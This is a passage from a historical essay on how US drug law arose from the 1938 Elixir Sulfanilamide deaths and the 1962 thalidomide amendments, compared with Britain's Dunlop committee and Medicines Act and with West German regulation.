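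The exhibition helped to win over women's organisations, which became the bill's most persistent supporters, but the bill still made slow progress. Copeland introduced revised versions in 1934, 1935 and 1937 as he tried to satisfy one interest after another. Three disputes did most of the damage:

- *Seizures.* The FDA's practice with a dangerous or grossly fraudulent product was to seize it in many places at once. Makers of packaged medicines wanted to limit it to one seizure until a court had ruled. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 for an amendment that came close to this.
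- *Advertising.* The FDA wanted power over false advertising as well as labels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, lobbied hard to keep the FDA out. In June 1936 this dispute killed the bill, when the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA control even advertisements that affected health.
- *Courts.* Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted judges to be able to overrule the department's scientists on safe limits for poisons in food.

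In March 1937 the Senate again passed a bill, and the House did not act on it for the rest of the year. The deadlock was less complete than the one over oil spills. Cavers thought there was seldom any doubt that some new law would pass, since even the industries accepted that they would have to live with one. It was unclear how weak the law would be. Industry lawyers had written rival bills, and the FDA's supporters feared Congress would choose one of those.

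### What the deaths added

After the poisonings, both houses of Congress asked for reports, and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, submitted one before the end of 1937. FDA officials argued that no new drug should reach the public without a government licence. Copeland introduced a separate bill, S. 3073, which barred the sale of any drug not generally recognised as safe unless the Secretary had found that it was "not unsafe for use". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate on 5 May 1938, but Congress added Chapman's version, with minor changes, to the main bill.

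Most of the provisions on drugs in the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) had earlier versions in the bills that Cavers traces.

| Subject | Law of 1906, as amended | Main bills, 1933 to autumn 1937 | Act of 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drugs | No ban | Ban on drugs that are dangerous when used as the label directs | Same ban |
| Claims of cures | Illegal if false and fraudulent | Illegal if false or misleading | Illegal if false or misleading |
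| Directions and warnings | Not required | Directions required; warnings required or left to regulations | Both required |
| Ingredients on the label | A few named substances | Ranged from almost no new disclosure to the full formula | Active ingredients, with quantities for 19 named substances |
| Cosmetics and medical devices | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| False advertising | Left to the FTC | FDA control proposed | Left to the FTC |
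| New drugs | No check before sale | No check before sale | Application with evidence of safety before sale |

The safeguard in the last row is the only one that came from the disaster and the only one that could have prevented it. The ban on dangerous drugs would have given the FDA a proper reason to seize the elixir, but only after people had started dying. The ingredients rule might not have helped either, because it required labels to list only active ingredients and certain named substances, and diethylene glycol was the solvent. But an application for a new drug had to state the drug's full composition. Cavers, who had helped write the 1933 bill, conceded that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed the bill.

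The deaths did little to settle the older disputes. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress gave the FTC control of drug advertising in a separate law. The apple growers persuaded a House committee to let any federal district court block the department's regulations. Wallace responded that it would be better to keep the old law than to accept the bill with that clause. He was willing to lose the bill's new rule on drug safety, although the rule might have survived in Copeland's separate bill. The House passed the bill with the clause on 1 June. Negotiators from the two houses then softened the clause and agreed to a limit on seizures, which Cavers considered harmless. Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June.

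### The sixty-day rule

Under the text of the 1938 law, a company needed an "effective" application before it could market a new drug. An application became effective automatically unless the government objected in time. The FDA's history page, *Part II*, describes this system as mandatory approval before marketing, but the law did not require anyone's approval.

The rule applied to any "new drug", meaning one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for the use on its label. It exempted drugs already sold under the 1906 law if their labels made the same claims about their use. The maker of a new drug had to file an application containing full reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label, with samples if the Secretary asked for them. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing, and the maker could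 then start selling the drug. The Secretary could postpone that date by written notice, but to no later than 180 days after filing.

The Secretary could keep the drug off the market only by offering the company a hearing and issuing a refusal before the deadline. The act allowed a refusal if the company had not done adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable", or if the results showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe. The Secretary could also refuse an application because of poor manufacturing controls or insufficient information. The company had to supply the evidence, and the government had to read it and act on time. If a drug later proved unsafe, the Secretary could suspend the application after another hearing.

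Copeland's separate bill had been stricter, because it would have made a company wait for a favourable finding. The rule that became law prevented a slow agency from keeping a useful medicine from patients indefinitely, but a dangerous medicine could get through if the agency was overworked. The protection depended heavily on the FDA having enough competent reviewers. In 1962 Congress replaced the default by requiring express approval, and section 505 of the amended act, *P.L. 75–717*, now refers to "an approval of an application".

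In the 1938 act, as in the 1902 law on serums, Congress let officials decide which tests a company should run, and they could tighten the requirements as the science improved. Most of the act took effect a year after Roosevelt signed it, but the rule on new drugs applied at once, so the FDA had to begin with the staff and knowledge it already had. The abstract of *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), published in a medical journal, says the FDA changed from a policing agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs to one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of drugs. According to Reason, the FDA worked out its new system of evaluation after 1938, with university professors and company researchers. The mandate therefore created much of the FDA's capacity to judge new drugs.

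The new power also let the FDA make better use of a small staff. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, stresses the difference between regulating a product already on the market and being able to keep it off. He argues that with a veto, the FDA could influence research, advertising and medical practice far more than its resources would suggest. Recovering the bottles of elixir took almost the entire field force, whereas one reviewer who recognised the solvent's name in an application could have stopped the product before anyone drank it.

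### Did public outcry produce the law?

In the standard account, which the FDA also gives, the deaths caused a public outcry that changed the drug provisions of the stalled bill and pushed it through Congress. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 act to examine this kind of explanation, which they call a commonplace among scholars of regulation. They describe a "tragedy narrative" in which a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public becomes angry, and elected officials respond with regulation. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that regulation often serves the companies it regulates.

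In the tragedy narrative, officials do little until politicians give them new powers. Carpenter's later history of the FDA, which Reason reviewed, gives them a central role. In his account, the AMA broke the news of the poisonings, but the FDA took control of the story and used it to press for the powers it wanted. Reporters flew with FDA inspectors on what newspapers called a "nationwide race with death". The tragedy explains the sudden attention to drug safety, but it does not by itself explain why people came to see the deaths as a national failure of the law, or why licensing became the remedy.

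Newspapers at first played down the deaths as a story about Black southerners taking a treatment for venereal disease, although the elixir had been sold nationally and had killed many children. According to Reason, that changed after Wallace distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking it for a throat infection. AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* found that most articles on the subject in several pharmacy magazines shifted the blame to doctors or manufacturers. If either the early newspaper account or the pharmacy magazines' account had prevailed, Congress might have settled for punishing one careless company.

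Cavers's evidence also counts against the standard account. He found that the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, and then because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Many publishers feared for their advertising revenue. Five months after the act became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Cavers had worked on the draft and admitted he was biased. His figures are also for coverage of the bill, not of the poisonings, which the press covered widely. Members of Congress may have responded to public horror at the deaths even if few voters were following the bill.

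Outcry does seem to explain the new clause. The FDA's drafters had considered licensing impracticable in 1933, but in May 1938 the Senate passed a form of licensing without debate. Nothing else in those five years could plausibly have changed the politics so much. The deaths probably also helped get the bill through the House, which had ignored it throughout 1937. Junod doubts whether the bill could have passed without public support.

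The rest of the act owed much less to the outcry. Most of its drug provisions came from drafts the FDA had written or helped to revise, and they dealt with problems the agency had met in court. Copeland consulted the FDA constantly about amendments, and FDA official C. W. Crawford was the agency's main contact with the committees. Despite the public's anger, the FTC and the apple growers still won concessions in the months after the deaths. The anger had the most effect on whether a company should have to show that a new drug was safe, a question the older disputes had not touched.

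Without the FDA, Congress would probably still have passed a drug law in 1938, and might still have required some evidence of safety. But it could have started from one of several other bills. Charles Wesley Dunn, a lawyer for food and drug trade associations, had written one, and Hoge had written another for the makers of packaged medicines. Starting from either would have meant weaker rules on existing drugs. The FDA's preparation helped make those rules stronger, but much of it was the work of inspectors and lawyers, who knew what to ask for because they had spent thirty years trying to enforce the old law.

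## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law in the United States

Congress next rewrote the drug law in 1962, after a disaster that happened mostly in other countries. Thalidomide, a German sedative, caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. It was not on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had repeatedly found the application to sell it inadequate. The new law tightened the rules on safety, but it is best known for requiring evidence that a drug works. That requirement came out of Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation of drug prices, which began before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

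### Eighteen months of review

Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA on 1 August 1960. About a month later she received the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati's application to sell thalidomide as Kevadon. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors assigned it to her, the newest reviewer, because they expected no problems with a sleeping pill.

Under the 1938 law, the application would take effect after sixty days unless the FDA objected. Somebody reminded the reviewers on the fifty-ninth day, and Kelsey understood that the agency had once missed a deadline by accident. A reviewer could stop the clock by writing that an application was incomplete and listing its faults, and the company then had to resubmit it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, a paper on a later drug bill, notes that the FDA could in practice extend the legal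 period by asking for more information. Reviewers could hold a drug back for a long time without formally refusing it, as long as they had specific objections each time.

Three reviewers examined thalidomide, and all found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations of German research. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Animals had survived large doses, but they absorbed it poorly, so their survival was weak evidence that it was safe. Kelsey reviewed the human studies, which consisted of about thirty doctors' reports. Many were closer to testimonials than scientific studies, and she thought Merrell's claims were too favorable for such evidence. Merrell sent more material, but the reviewers still found deficiencies.

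Merrell had probably expected an easy approval, since the drug had sold widely in Europe. The company's representative, Joseph Murray, kept calling Kelsey and complained to her superior. He told her Merrell wanted to be on the market by Christmas, its best season for sedatives. John Swann, the agency's historian, says in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that this was a new level of pressure, but her colleagues and superiors fully supported her.

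Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. European manufacturers already knew about this side effect, but Merrell had not mentioned it to her. After a trip to Europe, Murray suggested that poor diet might be involved. Kelsey and her colleagues asked for documentation and told the company to question the American doctors who had used the drug on patients for months. These inquiries turned up several cases. On 25 May Kelsey wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly.

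The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Researchers had recently shown that fetuses and newborns could not handle some drugs as adults could, and she had once studied the effect of quinine on embryos. She reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months of exposure might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It offered to add a warning to the label but would not do another study. In September 1961 it brought its clinical investigators to a conference to argue for approval. They criticised the FDA until somebody asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and nobody had the data to answer.

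On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was taking the drug off the market. A paediatrician in Germany and an obstetrician in Australia had independently linked it to babies being born with stunted or missing limbs. Merrell withdrew its American application on 8 March 1962.

Kelsey and her colleagues at the FDA insisted that the company supply evidence of safety, as the 1938 law allowed, and the company never had enough. The FDA did not discover the danger itself. Kelsey admits the news from Germany surprised her, because her objections had been theoretical and she had not been thinking of missing limbs in particular.

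It is hard to judge how much of this was luck. The FDA had only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, several of them part-time, and low pay made it hard to recruit more. Another medical officer might have been less stubborn. But the chemist and the pharmacologist had also found faults, and a fault in the medical, chemical or pharmacological evidence was enough to hold up an application.

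### Twenty thousand patients

The 1938 law controlled trials much less tightly than sales. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, companies could distribute an unapproved drug freely to qualified investigators if they labelled it as investigational. Merrell used its thalidomide trials partly as advertising. Its sales staff told doctors that the drug would soon be on the market and that they didn't need to worry much about keeping records.

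Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. Swann puts the number of patients at 15,000 to 20,000, more than 600 of them pregnant. The FDA eventually found seventeen affected children in the United States, and the families of at least seven had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey thought the agency had probably missed few other affected children who were still living, but nobody knew how many pregnancies had ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

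For most of the review, the FDA did not know how widely the drug had been distributed. When Kelsey asked for the names of investigators, Merrell gave her thirty or forty, and in December 1961 the company sent its first warning letter only to a limited group. In early April 1962, Kelsey and a colleague visited Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just returned from Germany with photographs and case histories of affected children. The FDA then demanded a complete list of investigators. It received more than 1,000 names on 25 April, and inspectors set out to visit every doctor on the list. Merrell did not report completing its own recall until 20 July.

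Confusion about the drug's status in the United States also misled a researcher in Germany. He had written to American medical centres asking about similar deformities, and only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. The German manufacturer had led him to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he took the cluster in one city as a sign that the drug was not the cause.

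### Kefauver's bill and the leak

Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. He was investigating "administered prices", which a few large companies can set when they face little competition, and he moved from steel to prescription drugs. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes an earlier report on antibiotics, which found that three manufacturers made 47.4 per cent of all antibiotics by 1956 and that between a third and a half of the price went on marketing.

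During the hearings, which began in 1959, a former company executive complained about misleading advertisements and said that some of the products were useless. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill, S. 1552, that proposed changes to drug patents, federal licences for manufacturers, stricter control of trials and a requirement that drugs be effective. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. In June 1962 senators friendly to the industry, most of them Republicans, stripped the bill down at a meeting Kefauver did not know about.

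Taussig had already told a House committee about the deformed children that spring, while it was considering changes to the drug laws, and *The New York Times* and the Associated Press had run a few reports. Her testimony and the reports had little effect. Then, on 15 July, *The Washington Post* published a long front-page article by Morton Mintz under a headline that called Kelsey the "heroine" of the FDA.

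There is good evidence that Kefauver's staff leaked the story. Mintz, who wrote the article, says in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media* that the tip came from an aide to Kefauver, and he told Nieman Watchdog that Bernard Nossiter, a colleague at the *Post*, had passed it on. Swann, the FDA's own historian, says that Kefauver and his staff decided to give the newspaper the information. In a passage quoted by Asterisk, Carpenter calls the article "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". These accounts may draw on one another, but Mintz wrote the article, and Swann has no obvious reason to prefer a story of political calculation.

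On 1 August a Senate hearing revealed how many tablets Merrell had given away. President Kennedy warned the public that some might still be in people's medicine cabinets, and he gave Kelsey a medal. Kelsey says Kefauver's group had proposed her for it two or three weeks before the ceremony, after the government had already announced that year's winners. The House approved the final bill by 347 votes to 0 on 4 October, according to Voteview, and Kennedy signed it six days later. Time's *Medicine* (1962) attributed the law's passage to national shock over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three years of hearings.

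The same facts had been available in April, so the disaster alone was not enough to create an opportunity to pass the law. Someone trying to save a bill had to publicize the disaster, and he could present it as an American success story because the FDA had kept a careful record of its objections to the drug. The agency's testing capacity thus helped win support for the law. Carpenter attributes much of the FDA's power to a reputation that inspires both praise and fear, and Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug strengthened that reputation just as Congress was deciding whether to give the agency more authority. If she had approved it, there would have been many more American victims and probably an even louder demand for a law, but Congress might have been less willing to put the FDA in charge of it.

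### Where the provisions came from

The fullest evidence about who proposed which changes comes from Theodore Ellenbogen, a lawyer who drafted bills for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the FDA's parent department. In an interview (National Library of Medicine, *Theodore Ellenbogen*, 1974), he said that the department had been considering changes to the law on new drugs and antibiotics long before Kefauver proposed any. Its officials, including the FDA's commissioner, described these ideas at Kefauver's hearings, though strictly they should have waited for the administration to clear them. Kefauver then put the ideas in his bill.

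Ellenbogen firmly disagreed with the historian interviewing him, who thought Kefauver had prodded the FDA into action. Ellenbogen had drafted the department's own bills, so he had a stake in the answer, and he edited the transcript heavily. But he credited Kefauver with the provisions on drug names and the proposal to license manufacturers. He said the FDA had been unenthusiastic about the plan to standardise names, which he supported after telephoning an expert who had testified about it.

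The table sets out the main provisions of the *Drug Amendments of 1962* and their probable origins.

| Subject | Law of 1962 | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | A new drug needs "substantial evidence" that it does what the label claims | Department's proposals, taken up by Kefauver |
| Approval | No sale without approval; the government has 180 days to approve or offer a hearing | A known weakness of the 1938 rule |
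| Trials | Regulations may require animal tests first, signed agreements with doctors, and records | Kefauver's bill and the thalidomide trials |
| Consent | Doctors must tell patients that a drug is experimental and obtain consent, with exceptions | Senator Jacob Javits, after thalidomide |
| Antibiotics | Government certification extends to all antibiotics for human use, unless exempted | Department's proposals |
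| Names | The drug's established name must appear at least half as large as the brand name | Kefauver |
| Advertising | Prescription drug advertisements must summarise side effects and effectiveness | Kefauver's hearings |
| Factories | Makers must follow good manufacturing practice; inspectors may see more records | Department's proposals on inspection |
| Manufacturers | Makers must register | Probably a weaker version of Kefauver's licences |

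The act defined "substantial evidence" as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Such experts had to be able to conclude from these investigations, fairly and responsibly, that the drug would have the effect claimed. The definition did not mention randomised or double-blind trials, but according to Swann, the FDA came to require them as it interpreted the law.

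Before 1962, the FDA found it tedious to withdraw an application that had taken effect. This was one reason Kelsey wanted every problem settled before an application took effect. The new act let the Secretary suspend approval immediately if a drug posed an imminent hazard.

The consent rule came directly from what inspectors learned when they visited the doctors on Merrell's list. Many patients had not known they were taking an experimental drug, and some doctors had not understood its status either. Javits asked in the Senate whether people knew when they were receiving such drugs, and Congress added the requirement at the last minute. It included a wide exception that let doctors skip consent if it was not feasible or, in their judgment, was against the patient's interests.

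Kefauver did not get most of what he had originally sought. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an FDA exhibit, notes that many parts of his bill survived but his price controls did not. The act included a section on drug patent information but did not change the patents themselves. The FDA fared better and gained authority over prescription drug advertising, which it had lost to the Federal Trade Commission in 1938.

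### Were reviewers already judging effectiveness?

Carpenter argues that the 1962 law largely codified existing FDA practice. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he describes reviewers in the 1950s who already considered whether drugs worked, although the statute mentioned only safety.

According to Swann, the FDA decided in selected cases that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective. Nearly every drug can do some harm, so whether it is safe enough depends on what it does for the patient. A doctor may accept severe side effects from a medicine that stops a cancer, but not from a sleeping pill.

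In her review of thalidomide, Kelsey compared benefits with risks two years before Congress told the FDA to do so. She first objected that Merrell's evidence did not support its claims for the drug, and she asked for better clinical studies of those claims as well as proof of safety. When the company argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because people could not use it to kill themselves, she replied in effect that this advantage did not outweigh the unknown risks.

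Before the 1962 law, the FDA already had a legal basis for judging the efficacy of antibiotics. It certified five groups of them before sale, and its standard included efficacy. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard 1973) covers the insulin and antibiotic certification amendments in a separate chapter, between the 1938 act and the changes of 1948. The 1962 law extended certification to antibiotics that the earlier rules did not cover.

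FDA reviewers did not apply the standard consistently. When Kelsey arrived, she was shocked by the poor quality of the studies in many applications. Mintz describes how the FDA approved Enovid, the first birth control pill, in 1960 based on a series in which only 132 women had taken it continuously for a year or more. The main concern was long-term safety, but a demanding reviewer would hardly have accepted such weak evidence of effectiveness either. The old statute also gave the FDA no clear reason to refuse a drug that was harmless but useless. FDA officials asked for a new power, presumably because they thought the old one was not enough.

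Carpenter is therefore probably right about where the idea came from, but "codification" understates how much the law changed. Before 1962 a reviewer could ask for evidence of effectiveness when it seemed relevant to safety. Afterwards companies had to provide evidence of effectiveness from controlled studies for every new drug.

### A safety disaster and an effectiveness law

The effectiveness rule would not have prevented the harm that thalidomide did. The drug worked as a sedative, and a well-run sleep trial could have shown this without including any pregnant women. The existing safety law had already kept it off the American market. Thalidomide exposed a weakness in the rules on trials, which the new provisions addressed. If Merrell had been required to report its animal tests and name its investigators beforehand, the FDA could have objected before 20,000 people took the drug, or at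 least found those people sooner.

Better testing might still have missed the danger. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of animal testing, points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, the most widely used laboratory animals. It calls the 1938 and 1962 laws examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". That description fits the consent amendment better than the effectiveness rule. Kefauver's subcommittee had spent more than two years on the drug industry, and the department had been working on its proposals for at least as long. Congress acted quickly in August and September 1962, but most of the bill's main ideas predated the crisis.

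The 1962 law is a clear example of a prepared proposal passing because the politics had changed, even though it did not fit the disaster very well. In 1938, by contrast, Congress had taken a bill that did not directly address the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster and added a rule that did. The 1962 effectiveness rule had good arguments behind it, since patients who take a useless medicine waste money and may go without a better one, but those arguments were not about thalidomide.

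Preparation also affected which proposals survived. Kefauver's staff, drawing on three years of hearings, had worked at least as hard on prices and patents as the FDA had on effectiveness. Mintz thought the industry objected far more to price competition than to tests of safety and effectiveness. Thalidomide made it hard to vote against stricter testing, but it had no bearing on drug prices.

### Thousands of older drugs

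The new law soon gave the FDA more work than it could do. Kelsey became head of the branch that reviewed plans for human trials, with about twelve or thirteen physicians. They started with two or three hundred plans, and by the mid-1970s companies and doctors were submitting six to nine hundred a year. Some companies still distributed experimental drugs too widely. For example, the FDA again learned only afterwards which investigators had received DMSO, a solvent that doctors were testing as a medicine.

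The older drugs were a bigger problem. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA let thousands of products onto the market after reviewing them for safety. Congress gave their makers two years before the agency could withdraw a product solely because it lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. That period ended in October 1964, but the FDA had far too few experts to examine all the claims. In 1966 it commissioned the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to do the first assessment. The Academy organised thirty panels of outside specialists.

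The panels considered about 4,000 products, for which manufacturers made some 16,500 claims. According to the Supreme Court's summary in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), about 70 per cent of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and only 434 products were effective for all their claimed uses. These figures also count against the strong form of Carpenter's argument. Many failures were to be expected because the panels were judging old studies by a newer and stricter standard, but a rate this high suggests that reviewers before 1962 had often let claims of effectiveness pass.

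The FDA then had to act on the findings. Manufacturers could request hearings and go to court, and some did so with very little evidence. One company that sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies. It argued before the US Supreme Court that its products were exempt under a clause protecting certain drugs already on sale in 1962. The Court ruled against it in 1973.

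A year earlier, after public health groups sued over the delays, a federal judge had ordered the FDA to finish within four years. It took much longer, and by 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective but had still not settled the remaining 167. Many products had stayed on sale because good evidence supported at least one of their uses.

The FDA could therefore judge drugs well at the time of the crisis, but only on a small scale. Three reviewers could hold up one bad application for eighteen months, but the agency needed outside panels and more than twenty years to apply the same kind of judgment to a whole market. It built much of its lasting capacity during that time. It began using expert advisory committees regularly after 1962, and from about 1965 it put physicians, chemists and pharmacologists together in the same divisions, whereas Kelsey and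 Oyama had worked in different buildings.

### Fewer new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the most influential criticism of the law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1973. He found that the average number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) reaching the American market fell from about 42 a year in 1951–1962 to about 16 in 1963–1970. Tantibanchachai reports a similar drop, from 46.2 to 15.7.

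The number of new drugs could have fallen after 1962 for other reasons, so Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the amendments. He used the years before 1962 to work out how the number of new drugs had varied with demand, which he measured partly by earlier sales of prescription drugs. This relationship predicted that new drugs would keep arriving at roughly the old rate after 1962, and he attributed the shortfall to the amendments.

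He also tried to measure the benefit. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have learned this from experience, and sales of a typical new drug would have fallen in the years after its launch. Once the law had removed the useless drugs, sales should have fallen less. He found little sign of such a change and concluded that patients had never wasted much money on ineffective new drugs. He estimated that the losses from reduced innovation exceeded the savings by enough to make the law's net effect similar to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

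Critics questioned both halves of this calculation. Innovation was slowing in other countries too, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that American regulation had a substantial effect, but also that Peltzman's method overstated it, because part of the decline would have happened anyway. A simple count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old sedative the same weight as a cure for a fatal disease.

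His estimate of the benefit is more doubtful. It relies on doctors being able to tell from experience whether a drug works, which is often difficult because many patients recover without treatment and others feel better after taking any pill. The Academy's panels found thousands of unsupported claims for drugs that doctors had been prescribing for years. A 1977 article in the Cato Institute's archive argues that an unregulated drug market gives buyers poor information. Its evidence is that manufacturers generally made more extensive claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States.

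Peltzman's estimate of savings also left out the spread of randomised trials, whose value is hard to price. Companies had begun to use these trials before 1962, but the FDA's demands made them standard, and doctors everywhere could use the results. A former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's book in *Asterisk* regards such methods as tools for finding the truth, and credits the agency with helping to spread them.

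The reviewer concedes that lengthy FDA reviews have delayed access to treatments, but says that the "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Europe before the United States, has ended. In recent years the FDA has reviewed drugs faster than any other agency in the world, with the effectiveness rule still in force. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund more review staff, and the agency's total staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. A shortage of review staff therefore probably caused at least some of the delay after 1962. But more staff would not have removed the cost of the trials, which may have kept companies from developing some drugs at all.

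## Thalidomide in Britain and West Germany, which had no drug approval agency

While Kelsey was holding thalidomide back in Washington, doctors in Britain and West Germany were prescribing it. Neither country had an agency that reviewed new medicines before they went on sale, so the disaster allows a rough comparison with the United States, which did. Congress tightened American law less than a year after the German manufacturer withdrew the drug. Britain first set up a voluntary committee and did not begin compulsory licensing until 1971. West Germany had by far the most victims of the three, some 5,000 children according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, and did not require drug approval until 1978.

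### The Dunlop committee

British law in the 1950s treated medicines as ordinary goods that anyone could sell anywhere, apart from a limited list of substances. Most of this law dated from between the wars, the health minister, Kenneth Robinson, told the House of Commons in 1968 (Hansard, *Medicines Bill*). Officials were quietly discussing reform before the thalidomide disaster, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, but Parliament had passed nothing.

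Thalidomide left the British market in December 1961. The campaign group Social Audit points out that there was no public inquiry. It quotes Labour's health spokesman, who said in 1963 that people had suddenly realised a company could sell any drug, "however inadequately tested, without having to satisfy any independent body".

The government's medical advisers formed a sub-committee under Lord Cohen of Birkenhead, and most of its members recommended a voluntary system of review. Two members, including the MP Sir Hugh Linstead, dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not meet the need and wanted a thorough revision of drug law. The government sided with the majority. Its spokesman told the House of Lords in April 1963 that it was reviewing the law, but that a statute on such a large subject would take time and drug safety should not wait for it (Hansard, 1963).

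Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh physician, chaired the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, which started work at the beginning of 1964. Its members were practising doctors who served without pay. According to The Spectator's *Living with Drugs*, a small full-time staff of experienced doctors and pharmacists supported them.

The committee judged whether a drug's toxicity tests were adequate before a company tried it on patients, and judged the clinical trials before the company put it on sale. Afterwards it collected doctors' reports of suspected side effects, sent in on yellow cards. It had no legal power to enforce its decisions, but the manufacturers had agreed in advance to submit their new products and abide by them.

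This made the committee much like today's voluntary testing institutes, except that it examined the companies' data rather than running its own tests, and that the companies' promise gave it something close to a veto.

The committee handled a lot of work for a part-time body. Hansard (1972) lists 2,907 new submissions in less than four years: 791 in 1968, 848 in 1969, 714 in 1970 and 554 in the first eight months of 1971. The committee also considered special questions, such as the safety of oral contraceptives, and a list of 369 drugs that the FDA regarded as dangerous and ineffective.

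As far as anyone could tell, the companies kept their promise. In the five years to March 1972 the committee and its successor asked for restrictions on sale, warnings and changes to a drug's recommended uses, and the companies agreed every time. But neither body recommended taking a product off the market entirely, which would have been the hardest test of the agreement. Some companies did withdraw products after informal talks with the staff, though the minister had no precise figures. The companies also knew that the government was preparing legislation, which gave them a good reason to show that cooperation worked.

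### The Medicines Act 1968

The committee itself wanted a statute. It said in its report for 1965 that its lack of powers had not hampered it, thanks to the manufacturers, but that Parliament should make the arrangements permanent. In April 1966, according to Hansard (1966), Robinson, who had become minister after Labour won the 1964 election, told MPs that he would introduce legislation when parliamentary time permitted and that a voluntary scheme was meanwhile operating with full cooperation. He published his plans in September 1967, and the Medicines Act became law on 25 October 1968.

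Under the Act a company needed a certificate before it began a clinical trial and a product licence before it sold the drug. Ministers granted the licences and had to consider safety, quality and efficacy. Robinson explained that a drug with serious side effects might still get a licence if it treated a more dangerous disease, while an effective remedy for a trivial complaint might not. FDA reviewers had reasoned similarly before 1962. A company did not have to show that its drug was better than a rival's, and ministers could not refuse a licence because of the drug's price.

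Robinson gave the Dunlop committee a good deal of credit. If he had introduced the bill four years earlier, without the committee's experience, he said, "it would have been a less good Bill". He had learned mostly about procedure. The voluntary scheme had worked quickly because the committee's staff could simply talk to a company's staff when a problem came up. Robinson therefore planned to combine the expert committees' secretariat with the new licensing staff and keep the formal procedures in the background. The Act also obliged ministers to consult an expert committee before refusing a licence on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy.

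Robinson's tribute to the committee was a concession. According to The Spectator (1970), which disliked the Act, he had attacked the voluntary system when the previous government proposed it and had said that it wouldn't work. His praise therefore deserves more weight than the usual compliments in a parliamentary speech.

However, the habits of a trusted committee were hard to put into a statute. Maurice Macmillan, who spoke for the Conservative opposition, supported the bill's aims but complained that it gave ministers very wide discretion. Robinson kept assuring MPs that he would use the powers flexibly. Macmillan replied, in effect, that the minister's good intentions would not be part of the law Parliament passed.

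Licensing began in September 1971, when the Committee on Safety of Medicines replaced Dunlop's committee and a new Medicines Division took on full-time scientific staff. Submissions to the committee fell from about 69 a month to about 37. The drop may simply reflect a new division of labour, since Robinson had said officials would send the committee only applications that were not clearly acceptable.

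Thousands of older medicines stayed on sale without any such examination. Britain began reviewing them in 1975, after a European directive, and finished in 1990. The FDA's review of older drugs took at least as long, so a lack of early capacity does not seem to explain why Britain's was slow.

### West Germany's register

Officials had been drafting West Germany's first national drug law since the mid-1950s, and it is dated 16 May 1961, six months before the manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal, withdrew thalidomide. Many people have assumed that the law was passed because of thalidomide, which Beate Kirk refutes in her history of the disaster.

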